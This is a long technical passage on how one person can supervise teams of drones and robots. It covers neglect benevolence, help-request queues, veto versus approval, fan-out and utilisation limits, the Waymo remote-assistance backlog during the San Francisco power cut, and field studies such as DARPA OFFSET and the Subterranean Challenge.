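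Even hand steering need not take more effort as the group grows. Bernard (2025), in *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, developed three ways to steer a group of drones with a single handle:

- The operator flies one drone and the rest follow.
- He drags a virtual point that pulls several chosen drones as if by elastic.
- He moves, turns or stretches the whole group about its centre.

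The software keeps the drones' communication network connected, and the handle's resistance lets the operator feel how hard it is working. In a study with 20 people, this force feedback shortened completion times when participants flew one drone. When they used the virtual point, feedback made control feel more effective but didn't shorten completion times. When they steered the group's centre, feedback made control more intuitive and they explored more ground.

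### When a later command works better

A command takes time to take effect across a swarm. In Walker and colleagues' simulation, each robot received the operator's new heading with a different error, and a consensus algorithm then aligned the robots' headings. If the operator sent another heading too soon, it added new errors before the robots had aligned.

Walker and colleagues use the term "neglect benevolence" for the idea that an operator may get better results by leaving a swarm alone for a while after a command, so that it can stabilise. A swarm shows neglect benevolence if the same command gives a better result when the operator sends it later. Neglect time, by contrast, is how long an operator can leave a vehicle alone before its performance falls below an accepted level. It assumes that performance declines without attention, whereas a swarm may improve for a while.

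Suppose two halves of a swarm fly 3 metres apart and lose contact beyond 4 metres. Each turn pushes them 0.8 metres further apart before their headings line up, and the spacing rule then takes 20 seconds to bring them back to 3 metres. If the operator orders two turns in quick succession, the gap grows to 4.6 metres and the swarm splits. If he sends the second order 20 seconds after the first turn, the gap never exceeds 3.8 metres.

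*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) defines the concept formally, proves that it occurs in a class of linear systems, and gives an algorithm for the best time to send a command. That time may come before the swarm has settled. Suppose a swarm starts bunched together, and every second it closes a tenth of the difference between its actual spacing and the spacing ordered. The operator has ordered 20 metres but now wants 10.

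| When he sends the new order | Time from the start until the spacing is within a metre of 10 |
|---|---|
| At once | 22 seconds |
| After 6 seconds | 6 seconds |
| After 29 seconds, when the spacing is within a metre of 20 | 50 seconds |

The swarm moves faster at first under the old order because that order's target is further away. After 6 seconds the spacing has reached 9.4 metres, and under the new order the swarm only has to hold it there.

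To find the exact best moment to send a command, software has to calculate how long the swarm would take to settle if the command were sent at different times. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests an estimate that takes less computation, based on the time since the last command and on how cohesive and well aligned the swarm is. Participants in an experiment on changing a swarm's shape also learned to approximate the best moment (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, 2015). Displays showing the values the swarm was converging on could help them.

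Evidence that waiting improves a whole mission is weaker. Walker and colleagues asked participants to find 40 targets, each of which at least six robots had to detect together. In one condition, messages were delayed by 10 seconds in each direction, so operators waited longer between commands. The average number of commands fell from 27.8 to 17.8, and the swarm stayed better connected, but participants found only 16.7 targets, compared with 19.9 without the delay. Adding a display that predicted the robots' positions raised the delayed group's figure to 18.9, which did not differ significantly from the result without delay. Because the delay also gave operators old information, the experiment cannot show how many targets they would have found by waiting with up-to-date information.

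### Requests for help

Vehicles with separate jobs run into trouble at different times, and an operator who checks each one in turn wastes attention on those that are doing well. A vehicle can instead detect its own problem and request help. Sycara and Lewis treat these requests as a queue that the operator serves.

When some problems take longer to fix than others, the order in which the operator handles them affects the average wait. Suppose three drones ask for help together, with problems that take 60, 10 and 20 seconds to fix. If the operator takes them in that order, the drones wait 0, 60 and 70 seconds, an average of 43. If he goes from shortest to longest, they wait 0, 10 and 30 seconds, an average of 13.

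Sycara and Lewis report two experiments with simulated search-and-rescue robots. In the first, robots' requests for help improved performance, but operators did worse when the screen showed one request at a time, in order of arrival, than when it showed the whole list. In the second, the robots had four kinds of fault with different repair times, and one version of the screen showed the request with the shortest repair time first. Operators who used this version made fewer false identifications of victims than those who saw requests in order of arrival. They also tended to mark victims faster and recover more robots, though these differences fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Operators who saw the full list did as well on all three measures but missed more victims than those who saw one request at a time.

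Taking the shortest job first can leave the most serious problem until last. A ground vehicle that has rolled over may take a long time to right, and it is useless until then. A vehicle that keeps exploring an area the team has already covered is quicker to redirect and still sends back some information. Sycara and Lewis therefore describe another model that accounts for both the attention each vehicle needs and what is lost by making it wait.

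A queue of requests cannot help with a problem that the vehicle has not detected. A drone searching a foggy cove with an ordinary camera may report no problems, so an operator who responds only to requests will never check on it.

### Approval, veto and silence

A vehicle may also need the operator's decision on a plan. It can wait for approval, as at level 5 on Sheridan's scale, or give the operator a limited time to veto the plan, as at level 6. Goodrich and colleagues call approval "management by consent" and the veto "management by exception".

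Requiring the operator's approval and giving him a veto lead to the same result if he answers in time and judges correctly. If he doesn't answer, the vehicles carry out no proposals when they need his approval, not even good ones, but carry out all of them, including bad ones, when he only has a veto.

Suppose a good proposal gains G, a bad one does harm H, and a fraction q of the proposals he fails to answer are bad. The veto is better if

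(1 − q)G > qH

Under a veto, a vehicle carries out its proposal unless the operator objects. If a good proposal gains 10 points and a bad one loses 100, this is better than waiting for approval only if fewer than one in 11 unanswered proposals is bad. A veto suits sending a spare drone to an unsearched cove, because a mistake does little harm. Approval is better for dropping the team's only life raft, because a drone that mistakes a floating log for a person cannot get the raft back.

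The fraction q may be higher than the team's usual error rate, because a storm that cuts the radio link can also spoil the drones' pictures. The operator may then be unable to respond just when the proposals are worst. Even with a working link, he may not use his veto well. Musić and Hirche warn in *Control sharing in human-robot team interaction* that as robots take over more of the decision-making, people become complacent and less aware of what the team is doing. If the automation then fails, they may react late or not at all. Approval at least requires the operator to act, although a busy operator can approve a proposal without reading it.

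A veto spares the operator from responding to proposals he agrees with. Goodrich and colleagues cite a review of existing systems that found the number of vehicles per person jumped where designers had replaced required approval with a veto.

### Transfer of control

Approval and veto both settle in advance what happens if the operator says nothing. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) proposes a more flexible plan, called a transfer-of-control strategy, which lists who may decide, in what order and for how long. For example, H(5)A gives a human five minutes to decide, after which the software agent decides. A strategy can also include D, a change to the team's arrangements that allows more time for the decision, such as postponing a joint task.

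They developed the idea after a simpler method failed in Electric Elves, a system of software assistants that handled meetings and other chores for a research group. At first, an assistant that had learned to ask its user for a decision would wait indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in a meeting room. The researchers then made the assistants act after five minutes of silence. One assistant then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. The fixed limit didn't account for how much harm a wrong decision could do, or how much each delay would inconvenience the others.

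Scerri and colleagues instead calculate the expected value of each strategy. If a vehicle waits up to T seconds for the operator and then acts, the value is

V(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t)[Q_H − W(t)] dt + S(T)[Q_A − W(T)]

Here p(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, S(T) is the chance of no answer by time T, and W is the penalty for delay. Q_H is the value of the operator's decision, and Q_A is the value of the vehicle's own. The integral covers cases where the operator answers in time, and the last term covers cases where the vehicle has to act alone.

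Suppose a drone has seen a pale shape in the surf and asked its operator about it. The operator's answer is worth 100 points, the drone's own choice is worth 70, and each second of delay subtracts 2. An answer would add 30 points, so waiting another second is worthwhile as long as the chance of getting an answer in that second is greater than 2/30, or 1 in 15.

If the operator can certainly be reached and answers at a rate of 0.2 per second, this product is always 6, so the drone should keep waiting. He takes 5 seconds to answer on average, and the decision is worth 100 − 10 = 90.

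Now suppose there is only an even chance that he is reachable. Silence then becomes evidence that he is not, because a reachable operator would probably have answered. After t seconds of silence, the probability that he is reachable has fallen to

e^(−0.2t) / (1 + e^(−0.2t))

The chance per second of an answer is 0.2 times this probability, so waiting is worthwhile only while the probability exceeds one third. It falls to one third when e^(−0.2t) = 1/2, which gives t = 5 ln 2, or about 3.5 seconds. The drone should wait that long and then act. The table shows the value of different waiting times.

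| Longest wait | Value if he is certainly reachable | Value if the chance is one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 70 | 70 |
| 3.5 seconds | 80.1 | 71.5 |
| 10 seconds | 87.3 | 68.6 |
| 20 seconds | 89.6 | 59.8 |

How long the drone should wait depends on what it can infer from the operator's silence, as well as on how likely an answer is at the start. An operator who is certainly reachable but answers at a rate of 0.1 per second has the same initial chance of answering as the one who may be out of reach. The drone should keep waiting for the reachable operator, however, because his silence doesn't change the probability that the link works, so the product stays at 3.

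An automatic receipt from the operator's station would distinguish between the two explanations for silence by showing at once whether the drone's message had arrived. The drone could then wait if the link worked and act immediately if it didn't. The average value would be (90 + 70)/2 = 80, compared with 71.5 without the receipt. In this example, the receipt adds more than five times as much value as the best choice of waiting time, even though it contains no human decision.

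The second-by-second test can give the wrong result if an answer becomes more likely later. Suppose a reachable operator always studies an image for 10 seconds and then answers. The chance of an answer in the first second is zero, but the drone should still wait, because 100 − 20 = 80 is more than 70. The full calculation of V(T) handles this case correctly.

A D action can make a longer wait worthwhile. Suppose there is an even chance that the operator is reachable, and the drone can inspect a nearby ledge while it waits. Switching to the inspection subtracts 5 from the value but stops the penalty for delay for 10 seconds. The operator has a 43 per cent chance of answering in that time, so the value is 70 + 0.43 × 30 − 5, or about 78.

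Electric Elves used a planning method based on these calculations for more than six months and made thousands of decisions about when to hand over control. Scerri and colleagues judged those decisions consistently sensible, although mistakes in a research office do less harm than mistakes in a rescue at sea. Users also wanted to rule out some actions completely, so the researchers added constraints that the calculation could not override. In the coast search, such a constraint could forbid a drone to drop the life raft without approval, however long it had waited for the operator to reply.

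### Two recent designs for sparse supervision

HECTOR and FleetScape are both designed to let one person supervise many vehicles and step in only occasionally, but they give that person different kinds of work. HECTOR's operator mostly changes the mission. He can add or cancel missions, change their deadlines or priorities, and assign particular robots to them. His requests go to team leaders, which divide the work among their members.

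The operator's requests can conflict. In one simulation, he raised the priority of a task while assigning ten robots of the type it needed to another job. HECTOR displayed the conflict and prompted him to choose between the requests, and he chose the urgent task. This is a form of approval before action, because the new plan cannot proceed until he resolves the conflict. If he did not respond, the teams would continue their current tasks.

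Fast planning makes these interventions practical. HECTOR assigns only about six tasks at a time and replans when teams make progress or new requests arrive. With 80 simulated robots, planning took 0.46 seconds on average and 0.76 seconds at most. A version that planned all known tasks at once finished the missions about as quickly overall, but one plan took 415.8 seconds, far too long for an operator to wait after cancelling something. With 170 robots and 100 tasks, HECTOR's slowest plan took 1.65 seconds, even when robots had a 10 per cent chance of failing.

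These tests compare planners, so they don't measure an operator's effect on a mission or how well people use the interface. One simulated relief mission shows the kind of knowledge an operator can add. The operator saw that a routine delivery was obstructing an urgent rescue, and cancelled the delivery to free its drones.

FleetScape's operator supervises the drones themselves and can let them inspect buildings automatically, edit a drone's waypoints or fly it by hand. Xu and colleagues tested the system with six experienced pilots, who each supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones in separate seven-minute missions. The pilots had to keep the drones safe, deal with faults such as lost satellite positioning, and cover as many of 532 inspection points as they could. Three times in each mission, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked the pilots what was happening.

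| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status, out of 1 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress, out of 1 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload, out of 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Pilots' awareness of individual drones fell mostly between 5 and 10 drones, while their awareness of the mission fell much less. Output per drone held up until 10 drones, then fell. That fall may not be entirely due to the pilots, because 15 drones at 32.1 points each earned about 480 of the 532 available points, leaving little work to share.

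Pilots also intervened differently as the fleet grew. With 5 drones, they took manual control more often, and one described rerouting drones to finish the smaller buildings first. With 15, they relied more on the automation and dealt mainly with exceptions. One pilot avoided some of this work by placing waypoints before takeoff.

Xu and colleagues consider 5 to 10 drones a practical range. They calculated an upper limit of 10.6 from the time drones worked alone and the time pilots spent attending to them, but expect radio delays, poor video and greater risk to lower it in real flights. Their sample was small. The task was also a routine inspection of known buildings, and a search for a moving casualty could be harder to supervise. Several pilots wanted to plan more of the mission before launch. Two also asked to group drones, such as all those at one building, and command each group as a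 unit.

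## How many vehicles one operator can supervise

Xu and colleagues calculated a limit of 10.6 drones for FleetScape. This is an estimate of fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can manage at an accepted level of performance. Fan-out depends on a vehicle's neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long the operator can leave the vehicle alone. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme define interaction time as how long the operator must attend to the vehicle before leaving it alone again.

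### From fan-out to waiting

Suppose each drone in the coast search can work for 120 seconds before the operator has to judge a picture it has taken, and each picture takes him 20 seconds. While one drone works alone, he can deal with 120/20 = 6 others, so he can manage seven in all. Olsen and Goodrich proposed the general formula in 2003, and Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, give an equivalent version:

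fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

With seven drones, the operator has no spare time. One round of pictures takes him 7 × 20 = 140 seconds, and each drone has to need him at the exact moment he finishes with another. If two pictures arrive together, one drone waits. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added the average waiting time to the denominator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

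An average wait of 20 seconds cuts the number of vehicles one operator can supervise from 7 to 120/40 + 1 = 4. Crandall and colleagues note that long waits usually mean the operator is prioritising badly or taking too long to choose the next vehicle. But some waiting happens by chance, and it increases with the number of vehicles. The formula needs the average wait as an input, so the wait has to be predicted separately.

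A queueing model can do this. Suppose each drone sends a picture every 120 seconds on average, at random moments, and keeps searching while it waits for an answer. The operator still takes 20 seconds on average, but a few pictures take him much longer. Four drones give him 80 seconds of work in every 120, so he is busy 67 per cent of the time, and five keep him busy 83 per cent. The average wait is 20 × u/(1 − u) seconds, where u is the share of time he is busy. The table compares this team with one whose drones stop and hover until he answers.

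| Drones | Busy, if drones keep searching | Average wait | Busy, if drones hover | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 10 s | 28% | 3 s |
| 3 | 50% | 20 s | 41% | 6 s |
| 4 | 67% | 40 s | 53% | 11 s |
| 5 | 83% | 100 s | 64% | 16 s |
| 6 | 100% | grows without limit | 74% | 23 s |
| 7 | More work than time | grows without limit | 81% | 32 s |

A fifth drone adds only a quarter to the operator's work, but if the drones keep searching, it more than doubles the wait because the operator has much less spare time to clear a backlog.

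Hovering keeps the queue short because a waiting drone sends no more pictures, but it also reduces the time drones spend searching. In a team of seven drones that hover while they wait, an average of only 4.9 are searching at any moment. Adding drones cannot raise that average above six, because a drone searches for only 120 seconds after each 20 seconds of the operator's attention.

For simplicity, both versions assume that the operator never tires, loses no time switching between drones and finds every picture equally urgent. The results also depend on how much his answering times vary. If he took exactly 20 seconds to answer every picture, the waits in the first version would halve. With four drones, the average wait would then be 20 seconds, the figure used in the fan-out example.

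### The 70 per cent threshold

Utilisation is the share of mission time in which the operator is busy with tasks other than watching. Designers often try to keep it below about 70 per cent. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) supported this threshold with an experiment on redirecting simulated missiles in flight, in which operators performed worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) cites the same work for a limit of 12 vehicles under supervisory control. Under the 70 per cent threshold, the operator in the coast search could handle at most four drones that keep searching.

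The threshold is more useful as a planning margin than as a fixed property of people. It comes largely from one kind of task, and the queueing table shows another reason for performance to drop in the same region, since waits lengthen quickly above 70 per cent utilisation even if the operator never slows down. Poor results at high utilisation may therefore come from late answers, worse answers or both. Better automation could remove some requests in either case, but a second operator would help most if the answers were only late.

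### Predicting performance from observed behaviour

Fan-out is a single number, so it can't show when a larger team does better in one respect and worse in another. Crandall and colleagues had 64 people direct teams of two, four, six and eight simulated vehicles, which fetched objects from a building that would blow up after eight minutes. The score was the number of objects fetched minus the number of vehicles still inside at the end. To pick up an object, participants had to find a US city on a map, a task that stood in for interpreting a camera image.

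Teams of six collected more objects than teams of two or four but also lost more vehicles. Teams of eight did not differ significantly from teams of six on either measure. The best team size therefore depends on how many collected objects are worth the loss of one vehicle, which neglect time and interaction time don't measure.

The researchers then built a simulation from the records of the 16 participants who had no extra help. It used four kinds of observation:

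- how a vehicle's situation changed while the operator attended to it
- how it changed while he attended to others
- how long he took to switch
- which vehicle he chose next

They edited these observations to predict the effect of a new design. They cut about five seconds from the time spent searching the map to represent software that suggested likely cities. They replaced long idle periods with new trips to represent vehicles that chose their own destinations unless the operator objected within 15 seconds.

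The other 48 participants used one or both of these aids, and most predictions fell within the margins of error of their results. The model predicted that both aids together would raise the score by 16 per cent with two vehicles and by 59 per cent with eight. Teams with both aids collected somewhat fewer objects and lost more vehicles than predicted. The model also predicted too few losses for teams of two vehicles that chose their own destinations. Crandall and colleagues suggest that participants may have trusted the automation too much, which the model could not represent. The model covers only independent vehicles that the operator handles one at a time, so it would need changes before it could describe a team that shares out coves by auction.

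### When many vehicles need help at once

Averages can make a large team look easy to supervise. Suppose 20 drones each need the operator for 20 seconds once an hour. The fan-out formula estimates that one operator could supervise 3,600/20 + 1 = 181 such drones, and these 20 keep the operator busy only 11 per cent of the time. But if fog covers the whole area and all 20 request help at once, the last one waits 19 × 20 = 380 seconds, and the average wait is 190 seconds.

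Five operators could cut the longest wait to 60 seconds, but they would have almost nothing to do for the rest of the day. If every drone needs the same decision because of the fog, a single instruction to the whole team is better.

A similar surge affected Waymo, a driverless taxi company, on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars make separate trips, so they are not a vehicle team, but they share a pool of remote staff. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before they cross. They passed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. A spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the traffic jams.

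Waymo's robotaxis made nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes during a December power outage, according to company data cited by San Francisco officials (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases and that at least three cars hindered emergency services, including an ambulance that was delayed 40 minutes. Dispatchers called the company's telephone line for emergency crews 31 times, and one wait lasted 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

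The queue may not explain every stalled car, because Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. But Waymo blamed a surge in requests. Its product director told city supervisors that the cars had coped at first, and The Voice of San Francisco reported that the remote checks built up towards evening.

How many cars one worker can support depends heavily on how often the cars request help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance staff are usually on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. They answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously. If each answer took 20 seconds, one request per car per hour would keep each worker busy 24 per cent of the time. One request per car every five minutes would create nearly three times as much work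 as the staff could do. Outsiders don't know the real rate, because all seven driverless-car companies questioned by US Senator Edward J. Markey refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Afterwards it began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dead junctions more decisively. This gives the cars some of the remote staff's role in deciding whether to cross. It should shorten the queue in the next power cut, but it removes a human check in some cases where a car has misread the junction.

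### One commander and a hundred vehicles

An operator can supervise more vehicles by commanding whole groups than by answering each vehicle in turn. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied this in a field exercise at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021. The exercise was the last in OFFSET, a programme on urban swarms run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The team's fleet had 139 multirotor aircraft and 44 ground robots, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023).

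The vehicles searched a mock town for coded tags that stood for information, hostile people, explosives and a high-value target, and then had to secure the target. Some tags could disable a vehicle. One swarm commander, who could not see the vehicles directly, wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. The commander launched the phases of a prepared plan and added play-based commands, such as surveying a building. Software could choose which vehicles carried out these commands.

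The researchers measured the commander's workload with a microphone, a noise meter and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. Neural networks turned these readings into estimates of mental, physical, speech and listening workload. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of a different task. Every five seconds, the software combined the estimates into one score, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload.

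Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable scores (about 3 per cent) were in the overload range, or roughly 31 minutes out of 17 hours. The main peaks, shown in the table, all came from the same commander.

| When | Overload | What the commander was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November, 10:07 | Highest score, 70.2 | Working out which vehicles were blocked and why others were coming back |
| 16 November, 10:23 | 2 min 10 s | Sending out larger groups, which caused more blockages |
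| 16 November, 10:43 | 3 min 35 s | Finding out which vehicles were active, disabled or short of battery power |
| 17 November, 12:44 | 4 min 15 s | Trying to issue commands during repeated system failures |

The longest overload occurred while the team was restarting the system with 30 simulated vehicles after repeated radio network failures, not when the fleet was largest. The commander's work came from these faults, which fan-out does not account for.

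The peaks on 16 November had more to do with the number of vehicles. Brown and Adams explain that satellite positioning could be wrong by up to 5 metres and that the launch area was small, so vehicles blocked one another's routes when many took off together. Commanders usually let the vehicles clear these blockages on their own, but official visitors were watching that morning, and the commander intervened early to spread the swarm out. During the 35-minute visit, 16 per cent of the scores were in the overload range, compared with 5 per cent for the rest of the shift.

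Commanders also found it hard to pick vehicles individually, which they had to do when they couldn't trust the automatic choice. In some shifts the software could assign a task to either real or simulated aircraft, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered staff nearby. Late data also caused trouble, and one commander described "flying blind" when sending out vehicles with the display at least half a minute behind.

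Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise 100 mixed vehicles, and report that the commanders completed their missions. Both commanders had helped to develop the system, so the result applies to well-trained people who know their system intimately. The result also depends partly on simulated vehicles. On 16 November the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, but only 91 physical ones were available, so at least 12 were simulated.

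The 3 per cent figure could be too high or too low. Stress raises heart and breathing rates, which seems to have inflated the physical score, but the modelled visual score could have missed moments when the display was overwhelming. The tags were also easy for the vehicles to recognise. Adams and colleagues expect that real objects would cause more false detections, which could add to the commander's work.

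Adding a second commander had mixed effects. In the final shift, two people split the team's half of the town, with 140 physical vehicles and 50 simulated ones available. The one wearing the sensors had no overload scores and felt the work had become easier. The other felt busier from having to explain actions that might conflict and work out who had caused what near the boundary.

### The people a ratio leaves out

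The swarm needed several people besides the commander. Safety spotters watched the field, other staff ran the software that passed on commands, and a team leader gave the commander instructions. A person with a Bluetooth device walked through the launch area to revive disabled aircraft. The aircraft could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes, so staff also had to change their batteries. Keeping 80 aircraft in the air on 15-minute batteries would take more than five battery changes a minute.

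Taranta and colleagues, who worked for the other main OFFSET team at Northrop Grumman, report that one user controlled 174 vehicles. They divided the human work into five roles, each sized to what one person could handle without overload:

- The swarm commander sets objectives and revises the plan, but does not command the vehicles directly.
- The swarm operator turns the plan into commands.
- The swarm health engineer watches the network and diagnoses faults in individual vehicles.
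- The field operations officer manages launches, recovery, maintenance and safety.
- Field support staff recover the vehicles and prepare them for the next flight.

The figure of 174 therefore applies only to the swarm operator. Counting field staff, there were far fewer vehicles per person. Taranta and colleagues expect swarms to need less field support as the technology matures. Longer-lasting batteries would reduce the field staff without making the operator's job easier, while a better display could help the operator without reducing the staff.

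### When the number changes during a mission

Vehicles also join and leave during a mission, and the operator's workload may depend on how many were there before the change. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues tested this with 34 people in two studies in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026). Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants named its colour and rated their workload.

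In the first study, swarms had 4 to 20 drones, and their size changed by no more than two drones from one clip to the next. After a small increase, participants generally rated their workload the same as or lower than when the size had stayed constant. After a small decrease, they rated it the same or higher, as if some of the earlier strain remained. Accuracy hardly changed. In the second study, with up to 24 drones, these effects on workload disappeared once the change reached eight drones. Accuracy fell after large increases and improved after large decreases.

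Hunt and colleagues recommend adding vehicles in small steps where possible. They also suggest that a large change could clear the leftover strain, but a large increase would be risky, given the drop in accuracy. Their participants only monitored drones, but the researchers point out that software can do much of that monitoring, and operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. The clips were also too short to show whether leftover strain lasts for minutes in a real search.

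### Why no single ratio is right

Studies of operator ratios disagree partly because they measure different kinds of work. Porat and colleagues found that experienced military operators could each supervise up to 15 aircraft but control the missions and cameras of only three. When supervision meant comparing each aircraft's readings with a paper checklist, one check took about five minutes, so checking five aircraft would take 25. Automation and a better display made supervising 15 manageable.

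| Vehicles per person | What the person did |
|---|---|
| 3 | Controlled aircraft missions and cameras (Porat and colleagues) |
| 6 | Directed vehicles one at a time, with no significant gain from adding two more (Crandall and colleagues) |
| 15 | Watched for faults in aircraft (Porat and colleagues) |
| About 43 | Answered requests from driverless cars (Waymo) |
| 174 | Commanded groups, with other people handling faults and logistics (Taranta and colleagues) |

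Porat and colleagues came to treat the ratio of operators to vehicles as an outcome of the design rather than a target. They found that a team of operators usually did better than one person controlling the same number of vehicles. One person did better when the tasks were similar or the search areas overlapped, because a team then had to spend time coordinating.

The ratio can change within a mission. Suppose the operator in the coast search spends 20 seconds judging a picture from each drone every two minutes, and five seconds approving a change to its plan every ten minutes. Each drone then takes up 20/120 + 5/600 = 17.5 per cent of his time, so a limit of 70 per cent allows four drones. If software filters out half the pictures, each drone takes up about 9 per cent, and he can manage seven. Without the filter, if fog doubles the time he needs for each picture, each drone takes up 34 per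 cent, and he can manage only two.

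## What happens to results when the operator is taken away

The ratios above measure how many vehicles one operator can supervise, but not how much worse the vehicles would do without an operator. To find that out, researchers have run the same mission, usually a search, with and without an operator's guidance. In the main comparisons, a person still approved plans or confirmed finds in the runs without guidance. The results therefore show the effect of taking particular decisions away from the operator, not of removing the operator completely.

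### Guiding a search

Cummings and colleagues made one such comparison with OPS-USERS. Two drones, an unmanned boat and an armed drone had to find and track moving targets and destroy the hostile ones. The vehicles divided the tasks using CBBA, the auction method described earlier. The operator identified each target and approved every weapon launch. He could also add search tasks in areas he thought the vehicles were neglecting, and accept or ask for changes to any new plan the software offered.

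Participants completed three ten-minute sessions, with a new plan available every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The baseline came from one "perfectly obedient" operator, who completed 27 sessions, accepted every plan almost immediately and never added a search task on his own initiative. The baseline therefore excluded human judgement about plans and search areas, but a human still operated the controls.

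| Result | Effect of the operator's guidance |
|---|---|
| Targets found | Up to 50 per cent more, and over 20 per cent more at every interval |
| Area searched | Up to 30 per cent more at the two shorter intervals, but no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Share of time that vehicles kept track of targets | No measurable effect |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

The operators who produced these figures changed about 30 per cent of the plans. They were busy 44 per cent of the time on average, well below the 70 per cent threshold.

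The planner's four-waypoint horizon probably explains why guidance helped with the search and not with the other tasks. An operator looking at the whole map could add tasks in promising areas beyond that horizon. For the other two tasks, the software already had the information it needed. Tracking needed less foresight because the planner could calculate when a vehicle should return to a target, and once the operator had marked a target as hostile, the armed drone only had to shadow it until he approved the launch.

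Cummings and colleagues did not vary the horizon, so this explanation remains untested. They also did not try a simple automatic substitute for the operator, such as a rule that sends a spare vehicle to the largest unsearched area. Such a rule might produce part of the gain.

The area the vehicles searched depended a lot on the interval between plans. A new tracking or attack task reached them only when the operator accepted the next plan. If tasks arise at random moments, they wait half the interval on average, or 15 seconds at the shortest setting and 60 at the longest. Vehicles searched when they had nothing more pressing to do, so slower replanning gave them more time to search. The obedient operator's vehicles covered more area as the interval grew, and at 120 seconds they did about as well as the guided ones. A designer could therefore have gained much of the area that guidance added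 at shorter intervals by lengthening the interval instead.

The same change would not have closed the gap in targets found. Even at 120 seconds, guided teams found over 20 per cent more targets while covering a similar area. Returning to a patch adds nothing to the area covered, but a moving target can enter a patch after a vehicle has left it. Cummings and colleagues conclude that the operators were better at judging both where to look and when to return to an area. In the coast search, an operator might send a drone back to a cove it had already searched because the tide had turned.

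These gains come from a favourable sample, however. Only nine of the 31 participants consistently followed the instruction to consider new plans when prompted, and the researchers analysed only those nine, who had performed significantly better than the other 22. If the nine found 50 per cent more targets than the baseline and the rest matched it, the average gain across all 31 would be about 15 per cent. It could be lower, because the researchers report that operators who refuse to work with the automation can make the whole system perform worse. The result is most useful to a designer who can select and train operators, and it does not show how much a typical person would add.

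### A field test with real robots

Simulations rarely include problems such as a vehicle getting stuck behind a chair. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) tested real vehicles in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, using a system that had tied for the top score in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a contest in searching tunnels, caves and buildings. The robots looked for objects such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin that represented a survivor.

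The researchers first reviewed four one-hour missions in a natural cave. Operators had steered by hand for only 3.6 per cent of the time, mostly to send robots into new areas, which had led to two extra finds. All four missions had earned the same score. Since the robots seemed to need so little help, the researchers then ran 12 half-hour missions at a test site in Brisbane to see how they would do alone. Each mission used three or four ground robots and had 16 objects to find. The operator could intervene as he liked in half of the missions, but in the rest he could not direct the robots after launching them.

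When operators had control, they used directed autonomy, in which they added tasks or marked priority areas, for 70 per cent of mission time. The robots worked without any direction for another 12 per cent. Operators steered by hand for 1.25 per cent of the time by one of the paper's measures and 7.6 per cent by another, so the experiment mainly tests occasional guidance.

Robinson and colleagues report that the teams found 90 of 96 objects with operator control and 81 without it. With control, the robots also covered about 11 per cent more ground. However, the paper's records of individual missions add up to only 79 objects without control. The operator appears to have confirmed the other two just after the half-hour ended.

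| Pair of missions | Objects found with operator control | Objects found without it |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first pair | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second pair | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first pair | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second pair | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first pair | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second pair | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 90 | 79 |

One pair of missions accounts for seven of the 11 extra objects. On the second course, the researchers added an obstacle that left only a narrow gap. In the mission without control, a robot got through the gap but then failed to generate a task that would take it further. The operator watching thought that a couple of waypoints, or briefly steering it past a chair, would have solved the problem. Another robot caught on temporary fencing and lost about seven minutes. Without this pair, the totals are 76 out of 80 with control and 72 out of 80 without it.

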